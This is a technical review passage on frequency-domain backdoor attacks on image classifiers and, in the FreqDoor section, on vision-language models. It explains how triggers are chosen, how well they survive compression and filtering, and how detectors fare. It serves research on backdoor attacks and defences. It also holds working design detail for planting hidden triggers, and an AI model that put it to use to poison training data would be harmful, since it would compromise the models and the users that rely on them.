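BadNets survived everything except the Gaussian filter. FTrojan's trigger is invisible, but it withstands JPEG far less well than BadNets' crude white square. Robustness seems to depend on the trigger's frequency. Qiao and colleagues' low-frequency trigger had an average ASR of 94.06% over the eight kinds of processing, but when the same search could choose from the whole spectrum, the average fell to 9.04%, close to FTrojan's 9.83%.

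### Compression before training

In their 2026 study of lossy compression, Li and colleagues compressed both clean and poisoned images, as happens when someone stores or uploads a whole dataset. They resized all images to 64 × 64 pixels and trained four networks on each of three datasets. The table gives FTrojan's BA and ASR after JPEG compression.

| Network | CIFAR-10, BA / ASR | GTSRB, BA / ASR | CelebA, BA / ASR |
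|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 91.02% / 10.82% | 95.23% / 30.02% | 74.29% / 30.23% |
| Pre-activation ResNet18 | 91.90% / 10.87% | 92.97% / 19.87% | 74.47% / 28.97% |
| MobileNetV2 | 90.76% / 11.29% | 96.53% / 14.20% | 75.29% / 26.39% |
| SENet | 93.29% / 11.38% | 95.29% / 27.30% | 73.91% / 31.38% |

The backdoor disappeared on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, the ASR of 14% to 30% was well above the about 2% expected by chance with 43 classes, so the networks apparently learned some remnant of the trigger. The CelebA result is harder to judge because the eight classes may differ in size and the networks make many mistakes even on clean faces.

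Li and colleagues also tested JPEG 2000, BPG and three compression programs based on neural networks, with similar results. FTrojan's ASR never exceeded 33% across all six formats, four networks and three datasets. They don't state the quality setting for the JPEG test, but their JPEG files for GTSRB averaged 1.9 bits per pixel, compared with 24 for an uncompressed colour image, so the compression was substantial.

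The failed backdoor still lowered accuracy. On GTSRB, networks trained on compressed images without poison averaged 97.2%, about two points more than those trained with FTrojan's poisoned images. Compression had removed most of the trigger but left the wrong labels in the training data.

### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Li and colleagues' results cast doubt on Wang and colleagues' conclusion that their filter results imply "a fundamental accuracy-robustness trade-off". After JPEG compression, Li and colleagues' poisoned CIFAR-10 networks averaged 91.7% accuracy, the same as networks trained on compressed images without poison. Wang and colleagues' filtered networks scored between 53% and 82%.

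Li and colleagues don't report accuracy without compression, so exactly how much JPEG lowered it in their experiment is unknown, but other papers allow a rough comparison. Their clean ResNet18 reached 91.74% on compressed CIFAR-10, about two points below the 93.92% that Hammoud and Ghanem obtained with a ResNet18 on uncompressed images. On CelebA it reached 75.27%, about four points below Qiao and colleagues' result for the same type of network. Differences in training could account for part of either gap.

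The loss was probably smaller partly because Li and colleagues' networks were both trained and tested on compressed images. When Qiao and colleagues used a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter to blur the images given to a network trained only on sharp ones, accuracy fell by about 25 points. Wang and colleagues say that they filtered the training images but don't say whether they also filtered the test images. If they didn't, their networks learned from filtered images and were tested on unfiltered ones, and part of the loss on CIFAR-10 came from that mismatch rather than from removing the trigger.

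How much useful detail these defenses destroy also depends on image size. In a 32 × 32 picture, a bird's head may be only a few pixels wide, so a 3 × 3 blur removes much of what identifies it, while in a 224 × 224 photograph the same blur removes only the finest texture. Wang and colleagues report filter results only for their small images. Li and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64 pixels, which adds no real detail, so compression had less useful information to destroy.

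Larger images may also help the attacker. A 3 × 3 blur reduces a trigger of magnitude 50 in band (15, 15) to magnitude 15, but the trigger repeats in all 49 blocks, and that might be enough for a network to learn. If so, the defender would need a stronger blur, such as 5 × 5, which would reduce the magnitude to 4.5. Shrinking the image also weakens the trigger. If the attacker marks a large photograph and the victim halves its width and height by averaging, the trigger loses as much strength as it does in JPEG's colour averaging.

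A more selective filter should reduce accuracy less than any of the filters in these tests. FTrojan's default trigger is in the chrominance channels (U and V), while most of the fine detail that helps identify an object is in brightness (Y), so a defender could blur only U and V. Converting images to greyscale would remove the trigger almost entirely, since its changes to red, green and blue cancel in the brightness formula, apart from rounding and clipping. Losing colour would make traffic signs harder to classify, because their colours carry meaning, but would not affect handwriting. Neither method would stop a version of the attack that also marks brightness, or the grey trigger that FTrojan uses on MNIST.

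The accuracy lost to filtering therefore depends on the images, the filter and the training procedure. Removing the trigger would necessarily reduce accuracy only if the network needed the same fine colour detail that carries the trigger, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

### Attacks that adapt

Hammoud and Ghanem proposed two defences, JPEG compression and an autoencoder, that alter an image's spectrum before the classifier receives it. The autoencoder loses some fine detail when it compresses and reconstructs the image. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 almost completely disabled the backdoor from their own frequency-domain attack, and JPEG lowered the attack success rate to nearly 0% at what they call 20% compression.

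They then showed how an attacker, who runs the training in their threat model, could respond by including compressed or reconstructed copies of the poisoned images. A network trained with compressed copies kept an ASR above 80% even beyond 25% compression, where accuracy on clean images had already dropped by 10%. The defence therefore works best against an attacker who hasn't anticipated it.

The adaptation makes the attack much less effective on unprocessed images when the attacker can poison only a few images. On CIFAR-10 with an injection rate of 0.2%, the ASR on unprocessed images was 72.31% without the extra copies, 18.02% with JPEG copies and 3.08% with a combination of JPEG and the autoencoder. At an injection rate of 1%, the ASR fell much less, from 99.44% to 96.48% and 90.11% respectively.

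Li and colleagues study attackers who control how the poisoned files are encoded but not how the victim trains. Such an attacker can protect FTrojan's trigger during compression, which raised the attack's ASR with ResNet18 to between 89% and 95% on the three datasets. But on GTSRB, compressing the images once more with ordinary JPEG reduced the ASR from 89.34% to 25.56% at quality 90 and 17.87% at quality 75. At quality 75, accuracy on clean images also fell, from 97.43% to 93.08%.

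An attack designed from the start to survive compression is harder to erase. Li and colleagues' version still had an ASR of at least 85% on GTSRB after a second compression at quality 75, and of at least 93% when they applied a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter to the training images. But an attack tuned to one format may not work with another. When they tuned a different attack, Narcissus, to one compression program, its ASR was 67.53% with that program and 11.07% with another. Re-encoding images in a format the attacker didn't expect might therefore help a defender, although one pair of programs is little evidence for a general rule.

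### The transparent film

The same calculations apply to Wang and colleagues' untested suggestion that a nearly transparent film could add the trigger in the physical world. Suppose the film shows the pattern as small coloured squares, each meant to fill exactly one pixel of the image. If the film is half a pixel out of place both sideways and vertically, every recorded pixel averages four squares equally. JPEG's colour averaging does the same, so 55% of the (15, 15) pattern and 0.24% of the (31, 31) pattern survive.

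Moving the camera twice as far away causes a similar loss because each pixel again covers four squares. The (15, 15) pattern also appears twice as fine in the image, and the network has never learned this finer pattern.

A film can also only absorb light, so it removes more from a bright surface than from a dark one, whereas FTrojan's digital trigger adds the same amount everywhere. Most cameras introduce further errors because each sensor element measures only one colour and the software estimates the other two from neighbouring elements. Many cameras then save the picture as a JPEG.

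The Post-it note that Gu and colleagues stuck on a stop sign avoided these problems because it was large, plain and brightly coloured. A film with coarser patterns and stronger colours might also survive being photographed, but it would be easier to see.

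## Later attacks that change the band or the transform

FTrojan leaves two spikes in the average spectrum, stops working after light filtering, and uses the same hand-picked coefficients for every image and dataset. Other frequency-based attacks avoid one or more of these weaknesses, but most have a more visible trigger or require the attacker to have a trained network or control the training.

### A trigger without high frequencies

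The simplest way to hide from a detector that looks for high frequencies is to blur an existing trigger before adding it. Zeng and colleagues, whose work slightly predates FTrojan, tried this on CIFAR-10 with five blurred patterns made from random patches and natural pictures. The average ASR was only 75.54% at an injection rate of 10%, and BA fell to 76.29%, compared with 85.50% for a clean network.

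They then searched for a smooth pattern that a network would learn more easily. The ideal pattern $r$ solves

$$\min_{r}\ \sum_i L\big(M(x_i+\lambda r),\,t;\ \theta(r)\big),\qquad r=\delta * g.$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, $t$ the target label and $\lambda$ the strength of the trigger. $M$ rescales the marked image to the valid range of pixel values. The condition $r=\delta*g$ means that the pattern must be the output of a low-pass filter $g$, which removes fine detail. The problem is hard because $\theta(r)$ is the set of weights of a network trained on data poisoned with $r$, so an exact search would have to train a new network for every candidate pattern.

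Zeng and colleagues avoid this by using a single classifier trained on clean images:

1. Start with a blank pattern and a random target label.
2. For each image that the classifier doesn't already assign to the target, calculate the pixel change that would move it towards the target fastest.
3. Blur that change with the low-pass filter and add it to the pattern.
4. After going through all the images, test the pattern on a sample and make the most common wrong label the new target.
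5. Repeat until the pattern changes the classifier's predictions on a chosen share of images.

The blur has to be applied at every step because the calculated changes contain sharp, isolated points. Without it, the pattern easily exceeded the roughness limit.

At the same 10% injection rate, the resulting trigger had an ASR of 97.25% and a BA of 84.54%. After one epoch, the ASR was already about 95%, while accuracy on the training images was still below 30%.

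This speed may partly come from the search, which stops only once the pattern misleads a clean classifier. The poisoned data may therefore strengthen a weakness that networks already have. Measuring how often an unpoisoned network gives the target label to images with this trigger would show how much of the 97.25% comes from the backdoor.

The search also requires a trained classifier and determines the target label, so the attacker can't choose it. The trigger is easier to see than FTrojan's, and Hammoud and Ghanem describe Zeng and colleagues' triggers as smooth but visible.

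A defender can use the same search to train a detector. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned their spectrum detector for one epoch on 10,000 clean images and 10,000 with the smooth trigger. It then classified images with and without that trigger with 82.49% accuracy, and detected 89.37% of images with blurred patterns it had not been trained on. When fine-tuned on a simple blurred pattern instead, the detector reached 95.67% accuracy on that pattern but missed the others.

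They explain the difference by measuring distances inside the detector. Images with the smooth trigger were closer to clean images than images with any other blurred pattern were. A boundary that separates smooth-trigger images, the hardest case, from clean images will therefore tend to separate the others too.

The retrained detector reduced the ASR of the smooth trigger to 19.72%, which implies that it stopped about 80% of the triggered images. Given its overall accuracy on a test set that was half clean, it must also have flagged about 15% of the clean images. Using the detector to screen the training set as well reduced the ASR only slightly further, to 18.03%. Screening at that rate would leave about 2% of the training set poisoned, which is probably enough to plant the backdoor.

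The smooth trigger also misled Meta Neural Analysis (MNA), a defence that learns to distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones. MNA's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a clean one, was 0.0776. Guessing gives 0.5, so MNA was nearly always ranking the backdoored networks as less suspicious. Reversing its verdict would have worked well, but a defender would have no reason to do that. Adding smooth triggers to MNA's training raised the AUC to 0.694, although the detection accuracy was still only 42.85%.

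DUBA, an attack by Gao and colleagues, is designed to be hard to detect in both the pixels and the spectrum. It uses a wavelet transform, which describes an image by short, local waves, to embed the fine detail of a second picture. It then mixes the result with the clean image in the Fourier and DCT domains to weaken the traces. The training images carry a weaker trigger than the test images, which makes the poisoned training set harder to spot but the trigger easier to find when the attacker uses it.

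### Searching among the low frequencies

Qiao and colleagues designed their attack, LFBA, to survive filtering. A 3 × 3 blur leaves about 93% of a DCT pattern at band (4, 4), compared with 30% at (15, 15), so moving the trigger towards low frequencies protects it. But low-frequency triggers are harder for a network to learn, as FTrojan's weaker results in those bands showed.

LFBA handles this by searching for a good combination of bands and magnitudes. It changes three coefficients, all within the lowest 18.3% of the spectrum. If that region is a square, it covers indices up to about 13 on a 32-pixel image, just below FTrojan's middle band. The search minimises

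$$\sum_{x} L\big(f(x'),t\big)+\lVert D(x'-x)\rVert_2 ,\qquad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon ,$$

where $x'$ is the marked image, $f$ a partly trained network that stands in for the victim's, $D$ the DCT and $\delta_i$ the amount added to coefficient $i$. The first term is small when the network gives marked images the target label. The second is a penalty on the size of the change.

Qiao and colleagues present this penalty as protection in both the pixels and the spectrum. They note that it has the same value in both, because the DCT preserves energy. But it doesn't distinguish a large change to a few coefficients from a small change to many. Adding 10 to three coefficients gives the same penalty as adding 1 to three hundred. LFBA is probably hard to spot in an average spectrum because it changes low-frequency coefficients, which are already large in photographs.

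The search uses simulated annealing, which usually makes a small change to the current solution and keeps the new one if it is better. If the new solution is worse by an amount $\Delta$, the method still keeps it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is a parameter called the temperature that falls over time. A solution that is worse by 0.3 has a 74% chance of being accepted at $T=1$ but only 5% at $T=0.1$. Accepting worse solutions early on helps the search escape from solutions that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall.

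The algorithm printed in the paper differs from this in three ways:

- **The direction is wrong.** It keeps a new trigger when the objective is *greater* than the best so far, although the stated aim is to minimise it. Followed literally, the search would end with the worst trigger it had tried. The surrounding text says that it adopts the better trigger, and the high success rates suggest that the experiments did so too.
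- **The temperature has no effect on acceptance.** It only determines how many rounds the search runs.
- **Each candidate is new.** The algorithm draws fresh bands and magnitudes at random instead of adjusting the current ones.

With the direction corrected, the printed procedure is a random search that keeps the best result. This could still work well because the trigger has only three coefficients, but the attacker needs a lot of compute to retrain the stand-in network for some epochs on every candidate.

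Qiao and colleagues compared LFBA with FTrojan at an injection rate of 5%.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | LFBA, BA / ASR | FTrojan, BA / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.41% | 99.39% / 99.72% | 99.36% / 99.94% |
| GTSRB | 98.55% | 98.42% / 99.97% | 96.63% / 99.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.14% | 92.91% / 99.88% | 92.53% / 99.82% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 54.60% | 53.64% / 99.90% | 53.41% / 99.38% |
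| CelebA | 79.20% | 78.79% / 99.91% | 76.63% / 99.20% |

The GTSRB comparison, in which LFBA appears to preserve accuracy much better than FTrojan, is unreliable. The FTrojan figures for MNIST and GTSRB match those in Wang and colleagues' paper to two decimal places, so they probably come from there. Wang and colleagues used a smaller network for GTSRB, and its accuracy was only 97.20% without an attack. On CIFAR-10, where the FTrojan figures differ from the original paper's, the two attacks are almost equal.

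On CIFAR-10, LFBA changed the pixels less than FTrojan did. Its PSNR was 44.3 dB, compared with 41.2 dB for FTrojan, which means about half the squared error. But the eye is more sensitive to coarse colour patterns than to fine ones, so a smaller error doesn't guarantee a less visible trigger.

Trigger strength and the number of coefficients can partly substitute for each other. On GTSRB, with a tight limit of $\epsilon=0.1$ for pixel values between 0 and 1, the ASR rose from 77% with one coefficient to 92.8% with four. With $\epsilon=1$, one coefficient was enough for an ASR of almost 100%. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the ASR fell below 20%.

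LFBA remained mostly effective after filtering, but JPEG compression at quality 50 lowered its ASR to 75.93%. It also adds the same amounts to the same coefficients in every image. Qiao and colleagues conclude that frequency inspection cannot find it because the average spectra of its poisoned images look as smooth as those of clean images. This is weaker evidence than a detector's error rates, because a small shift in a large coefficient can be invisible in a heat map even though a statistical test over thousands of images would detect it.

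### Choosing frequencies by the network's sensitivity

To choose the frequencies for their attack, Hammoud and Ghanem train a clean network and measure how much each Fourier frequency affects it. For each frequency $(i,j)$, they build an image $U_{ij}$ that contains only that wave, add it to a batch of test images with a random sign, and record the error rate. The error rates form a map of the network's sensitivity.

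The attacker then selects the $k$ most sensitive frequencies and replaces their values in each poisoned image:

$$x'=F^{-1}\big(F(x)\odot(1-M)+A\big).$$

$F$ is the Fourier transform. The mask $M$ is 1 at the selected frequencies and 0 elsewhere. $A$ holds the new values, which are the same for all selected frequencies within a colour channel. Because these replace the original values, the change in the pixels depends on the image.

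This trigger covers far more of the spectrum than FTrojan's. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it changes 100 of the 1,024 frequencies in each channel, or 9.77%. On ImageNet, the share is between 0.9% and 2%, depending on the network, which is still hundreds of frequencies.

The attack needs many more poisoned images for some networks than for others. At an injection rate of 0.2% on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 96.89% for WideResNet34 and 95.77% for DenseNet121, but 72.31% for ResNet18 and 0.44% for VGG19. For VGG19, it was still only 1.62% at an injection rate of 0.4%, but reached 99.39% at 1%.

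Hammoud and Ghanem assume an attacker who carries out the training and knows the network's design, but one of their additional experiments suggests that an attacker could choose the frequencies with a different network and only supply poisoned data. They poisoned a ResNet18 with frequencies selected for three other networks. At an injection rate of 0.4%, the ASR was between 93.63% and 95.16%, higher than the 85.05% with ResNet18's own frequencies. At 1%, it was between 96.92% and 99.12%, slightly below the 99.44% with its own. The result also casts doubt on how much it helps to match the frequencies to the victim's network.

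Matching the trigger to frequencies the network is already sensitive to may matter more for hiding the backdoor inside the network. Poisoning changes the sensitivity map, and a defender who can compute the map may notice the change. BadNets and Blend changed it strongly, and a trigger at random frequencies left isolated sensitive points scattered across it. A matched trigger left the map closest to the clean one. Hammoud and Ghanem point out that frequencies selected for another network do not guarantee this.

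Another experiment divided the selected frequencies into two groups, each with its own target label. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 and an injection rate of 0.4%, the two triggers had attack success rates of 96.70% and 87.69%, so one network can hold more than one frequency backdoor. The attack's main weakness is that JPEG compression or an autoencoder disables its ordinary version.

### Setting coefficients to target values

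Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, object that FTrojan adds the same pixel pattern to every image and that Hammoud and Ghanem's attack needs a trained network and wrong labels. Their own clean-label attack sets a few DCT coefficients to fixed target values, so the change to each image depends on its original coefficients.

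The attack uses the training images to choose its coefficients and their target values. It first filters the images and keeps the 50 frequencies that filtering changes least. Among these, it selects the ones whose values vary most between images, which makes the pixel changes as different as possible. It then sets each target value slightly above the average, but below a limit that the researchers found by looking at the results.

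This procedure measures variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean. That measure suits quantities that are always positive, but DCT coefficients can have either sign. A coefficient with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20 scores 0.5, while one with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 50. Unless the program uses absolute values, which the paper doesn't mention, the rule can favour coefficients that hardly vary.

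For the automobile class of CIFAR-10, the procedure selected bands (0, 10), (1, 9) and (1, 10) in all three YUV channels. Yue and colleagues also tried higher and lower bands and adjusted the target values to keep the attack effective.

| Bands | Target values | PSNR | ASR | ASR after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (28, 0), (30, 0), (31, 0) | 25–40 | 31.2 dB | 97.15% | 4.32% |
| (0, 10), (1, 9), (1, 10) | 65–80 | 24.1 dB | 91.00% | 86.12% |
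| (1, 7), (3, 6), (5, 3) | 85–130 | 21.6 dB | 88.18% | 84.68% |

The table shows the trade-off between visibility and robustness within a single attack. The high bands need the smallest target values and work best on unfiltered images, but a filter erases them. Moving to the selected bands solves that problem at the price of five times the squared error. Going lower still makes the image worse without any gain in robustness. (Elsewhere the paper gives the ASR of the selected bands as 95.56%, without explaining the difference.)

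Even with the selected bands, the change is large, with a PSNR of 24.1 dB and nearly 50 times the squared error of FTrojan on the same dataset. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, SIG has a higher PSNR, 25.1 dB, and only a slightly lower SSIM, although they call their trigger less visible than earlier ones.

The attack also works when the victim trains without labels. In self-supervised learning, a network learns to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture, and the user later trains a small classifier on those outputs. Yue and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 images, pre-trained a ResNet-18 on them with SimCLR, and trained classifiers on its outputs. The ASR was 92.08% on CIFAR-10, 95.57% on GTSRB and 99.68% on STL-10, another set of object photographs.

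The attacker cannot always choose the target label in this setting. On STL-10, the classifier labeled images with the trigger as "car" because the network had already linked the trigger to the features of automobiles. GTSRB has no class for cars, and there the classifier labeled them as a speed limit of 30, which the attacker could learn only by testing the finished classifier.

Varying the pixel pattern makes it harder to recover the trigger by subtracting a clean image from a marked one, but it creates a different trace, because each changed coefficient now has the same value in every marked image. Rounding the pixels to whole numbers moves a coefficient by only a few tenths, so apart from clipping, thousands of marked images would agree almost exactly in all nine coefficients, which clean photographs would almost never do. A defender with the training set could therefore look for values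 that recur too often, without knowing the bands in advance.

The same applies to Hammoud and Ghanem's attack. They argue that simple inspection of the spectrum may fail because the attacker can choose any values for $A$. This freedom defeats a defender who looks for one particular value, but not one who looks for repetition.

### Wavelet packets and very few poisoned images

*WPDA* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses wavelet packet decomposition, a type of wavelet transform. A wavelet coefficient describes detail at a particular scale and location, whereas a DCT coefficient describes a wave that covers the whole block. The decomposition applies low-pass and high-pass filters to the image horizontally and vertically, keeping every second value in each direction. This produces four smaller images, one with the coarse content and the others with horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail.

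After the first round, an ordinary wavelet transform divides only the coarse image again. The packet version divides all four regions, so two rounds give 16 regions and $N$ rounds give $4^N$. This separates the fine detail more precisely and gives the attacker many more regions to choose from.

WPDA uses the training set to choose its regions. It scores each region by averaging all its coefficients over all images and taking the absolute value. It then selects the highest-scoring region in each group of four, excluding the coarsest region because changes there are too visible. On CIFAR-10 with two rounds, this selects four of the 16 regions.

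Song and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of information that matters to the network, arguing that noise contributes little to the average. But the formula averages the coefficients before taking the absolute value, so strong detail can also score low when its positive and negative coefficients cancel. A region with coefficients of 50 and −50 scores 0, while a region in which every coefficient is 1 scores 1.

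WPDA takes its trigger from another picture. It decomposes that picture in the same way, replaces the values in each region with their average, and uses these averages for the poisoned images. A region with one constant value becomes a regular pattern when converted back to pixels, so the trigger is still a faint, repeating texture despite the different transform. With the simplest wavelet, a constant in the region for the finest diagonal detail produces a checkerboard of one-pixel squares, much like FTrojan's pattern at (31, 31).

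Song and colleagues reported an ASR of 98.12% on CIFAR-10 with an injection rate of 0.004%, or two of the 50,000 training images. At the same rate, the ASR was 85.01% on CIFAR-100 and 80.99% on Tiny ImageNet. None of the attacks they used for comparison exceeded 13%.

Two images could easily escape a person who checks the data, and they provide almost no data for statistical tests. But such a result needs especially careful controls. A strong pattern in the test images may push a network towards one class even without poisoning, so the ASR of a clean network is needed for comparison. The choice of the two images could also affect the result, since *BackdoorBench* found large differences between random selections even at an injection rate of 1%.

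### Mixing the amplitudes of two pictures

The Fourier transform describes each wave by an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. The phases largely determine where edges fall and therefore the picture's layout. FIBA, which Feng and colleagues developed for medical images, keeps the clean image's phases and blends in the low-frequency amplitudes of a second picture. The trigger therefore has no fixed pixel pattern, and because it lies in the low frequencies, it adds no obvious fine texture.

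FIBA's results depend heavily on how strongly the attacker mixes the two pictures. On CIFAR-10 with an injection rate of 5%, Qiao and colleagues measured an ASR of 68.83% and a PSNR of 29.7 dB. Hammoud and Ghanem measured 95.06% and 19.4 dB, or nearly 11 times the squared error. They also used a different network, but the stronger trigger probably explains much of the difference in ASR. In both tests, FIBA changed the images far more than FTrojan does.

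In September 2026, *FreqDoor* extended this approach to vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and reply in words. It mixes the amplitudes $A_c$ of the clean image with the amplitudes $A_s$ of a second picture at selected frequencies:

$$A'=(1-\alpha)A_c+\alpha A_s ,$$

with $\alpha=0.15$ as the default. The target is no longer a class but a piece of text, which the model inserts into an otherwise normal description of the image. The prompt stays the same, so a filter that searches prompts for suspicious phrases has nothing to find.

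The attacker needs much more control than in FTrojan's threat model. Poisoned pairs make up 40% of the training data, and the attacker directly trains the projector, the part of the model that converts the image-processing network's output into input for the language model. The table gives the ASR for three openly available models on two image-captioning datasets and two question-answering datasets.

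| Model | Flickr8k, captions | COCO, captions | VQAv2, questions | OK-VQA, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 89.3% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 83.6% | 92.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 54.5% | 79.6% | 89.6% |

At the default setting, the trigger's PSNR is only about 27.7 dB, and its squared error is roughly 20 times FTrojan's on CIFAR-10, although the paper calls it visually imperceptible. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.05 raised the PSNR to about 33 dB, but the ASR was only 20% to 32% when the researchers applied this weaker trigger to the already trained models.

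They also tested which frequencies activate the backdoor. The ASR was between 50% and 56% with only the trigger's low frequencies, and at most 4% with only its middle or high frequencies. This doesn't show whether these models could learn a high-frequency trigger, because the researchers changed the trigger only after training. The comparison is also uneven, because low frequencies have much larger amplitudes in photographs and mixing them changes the image more. The squared error was over 40 times as large for the low band as for the middle one.

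How well the trigger survives image processing depends on the model. On Flickr8k, a Gaussian blur reduced the attack success rate from 99.8% to 75.9% for InstructBLIP, but from 98.4% to 8.5% for LLaVA. After JPEG compression, the rate was between 53% and 64% on all three models.

Detection varies just as much. Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations among a network's internal responses, had an AUC of 0.990 on BLIP-2, 0.810 on InstructBLIP and 0.578 on LLaVA. The BLIP-2 value is inconsistent with another result in the same table, where Beatrix caught 57.6% of triggered images while flagging 5% of clean ones, because that result limits the AUC to 0.979. Even so, Beatrix clearly performed better on BLIP-2 than on LLaVA, where it was close to guessing.

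### Changing the phase

An attacker can also do the opposite and keep the amplitudes while shifting the phases, for example only in the colour channels U and V. Turning the phase of a wave by an angle $\varphi$ changes its Fourier coefficient by

$$2A\sin\frac{\varphi}{2},$$

where $A$ is the amplitude. The change is therefore proportional to the strength of that wave in the image, and the pixel pattern differs from one image to the next. With an amplitude of 100, a shift of 30 degrees changes the coefficient by about 52.

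Only rounding and clipping change the Fourier amplitudes. A detector that uses only those amplitudes, like the linear detector Li and colleagues trained for their compression study, would have nothing to detect. The DCT coefficients would still change, because each one depends on both amplitude and position.

Changing the phase distorts edges, where many waves have to line up. Moving a whole colour channel sideways by one pixel changes only the phase, provided the pixels that leave on one side return on the other, and produces thin coloured fringes. The eye is less likely to notice these than a shift in brightness. A defender could search for them by checking whether edges in colour and brightness coincide, although some camera lenses cause similar fringes.

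### How the attacks compare

The published results aren't comparable enough to rank these attacks. Injection rates range from 0.004% for WPDA to 40% for FreqDoor, the networks and datasets differ, and some attackers control the training while others only supply images. The table therefore compares the attacks' designs. CYO is Hammoud and Ghanem's attack.

| Attack | Transform | Band | Change in the pixels | Weakness or cost |
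|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | Block DCT | Middle and high, chosen by hand | Fixed | Filtering and JPEG remove it |
| Smooth trigger | Low-pass filter on pixels | Low | Fixed, apart from rescaling | A retrained detector catches most of it |
| DUBA | Wavelet, Fourier and DCT | Fine detail of a second picture | Depends on the image | Stronger trigger at test time |
| LFBA | DCT | Low, found by search | Fixed | Costly search, weaker after strong JPEG compression |
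| CYO | Fourier | Those the network is most sensitive to | Depends on the image | JPEG and autoencoders disable it |
| Target values | DCT | Chosen to survive filters | Depends on the image | Low PSNR |
| FIBA | Fourier amplitude | Low | Depends on the image | Low PSNR |
| WPDA | Wavelet packets | Chosen from the training set | Same trigger values for every image | Needs an analysis of the clean training set |
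| FreqDoor | Fourier amplitude | Mainly low | Depends on the image | Low PSNR, blur disables it on LLaVA |
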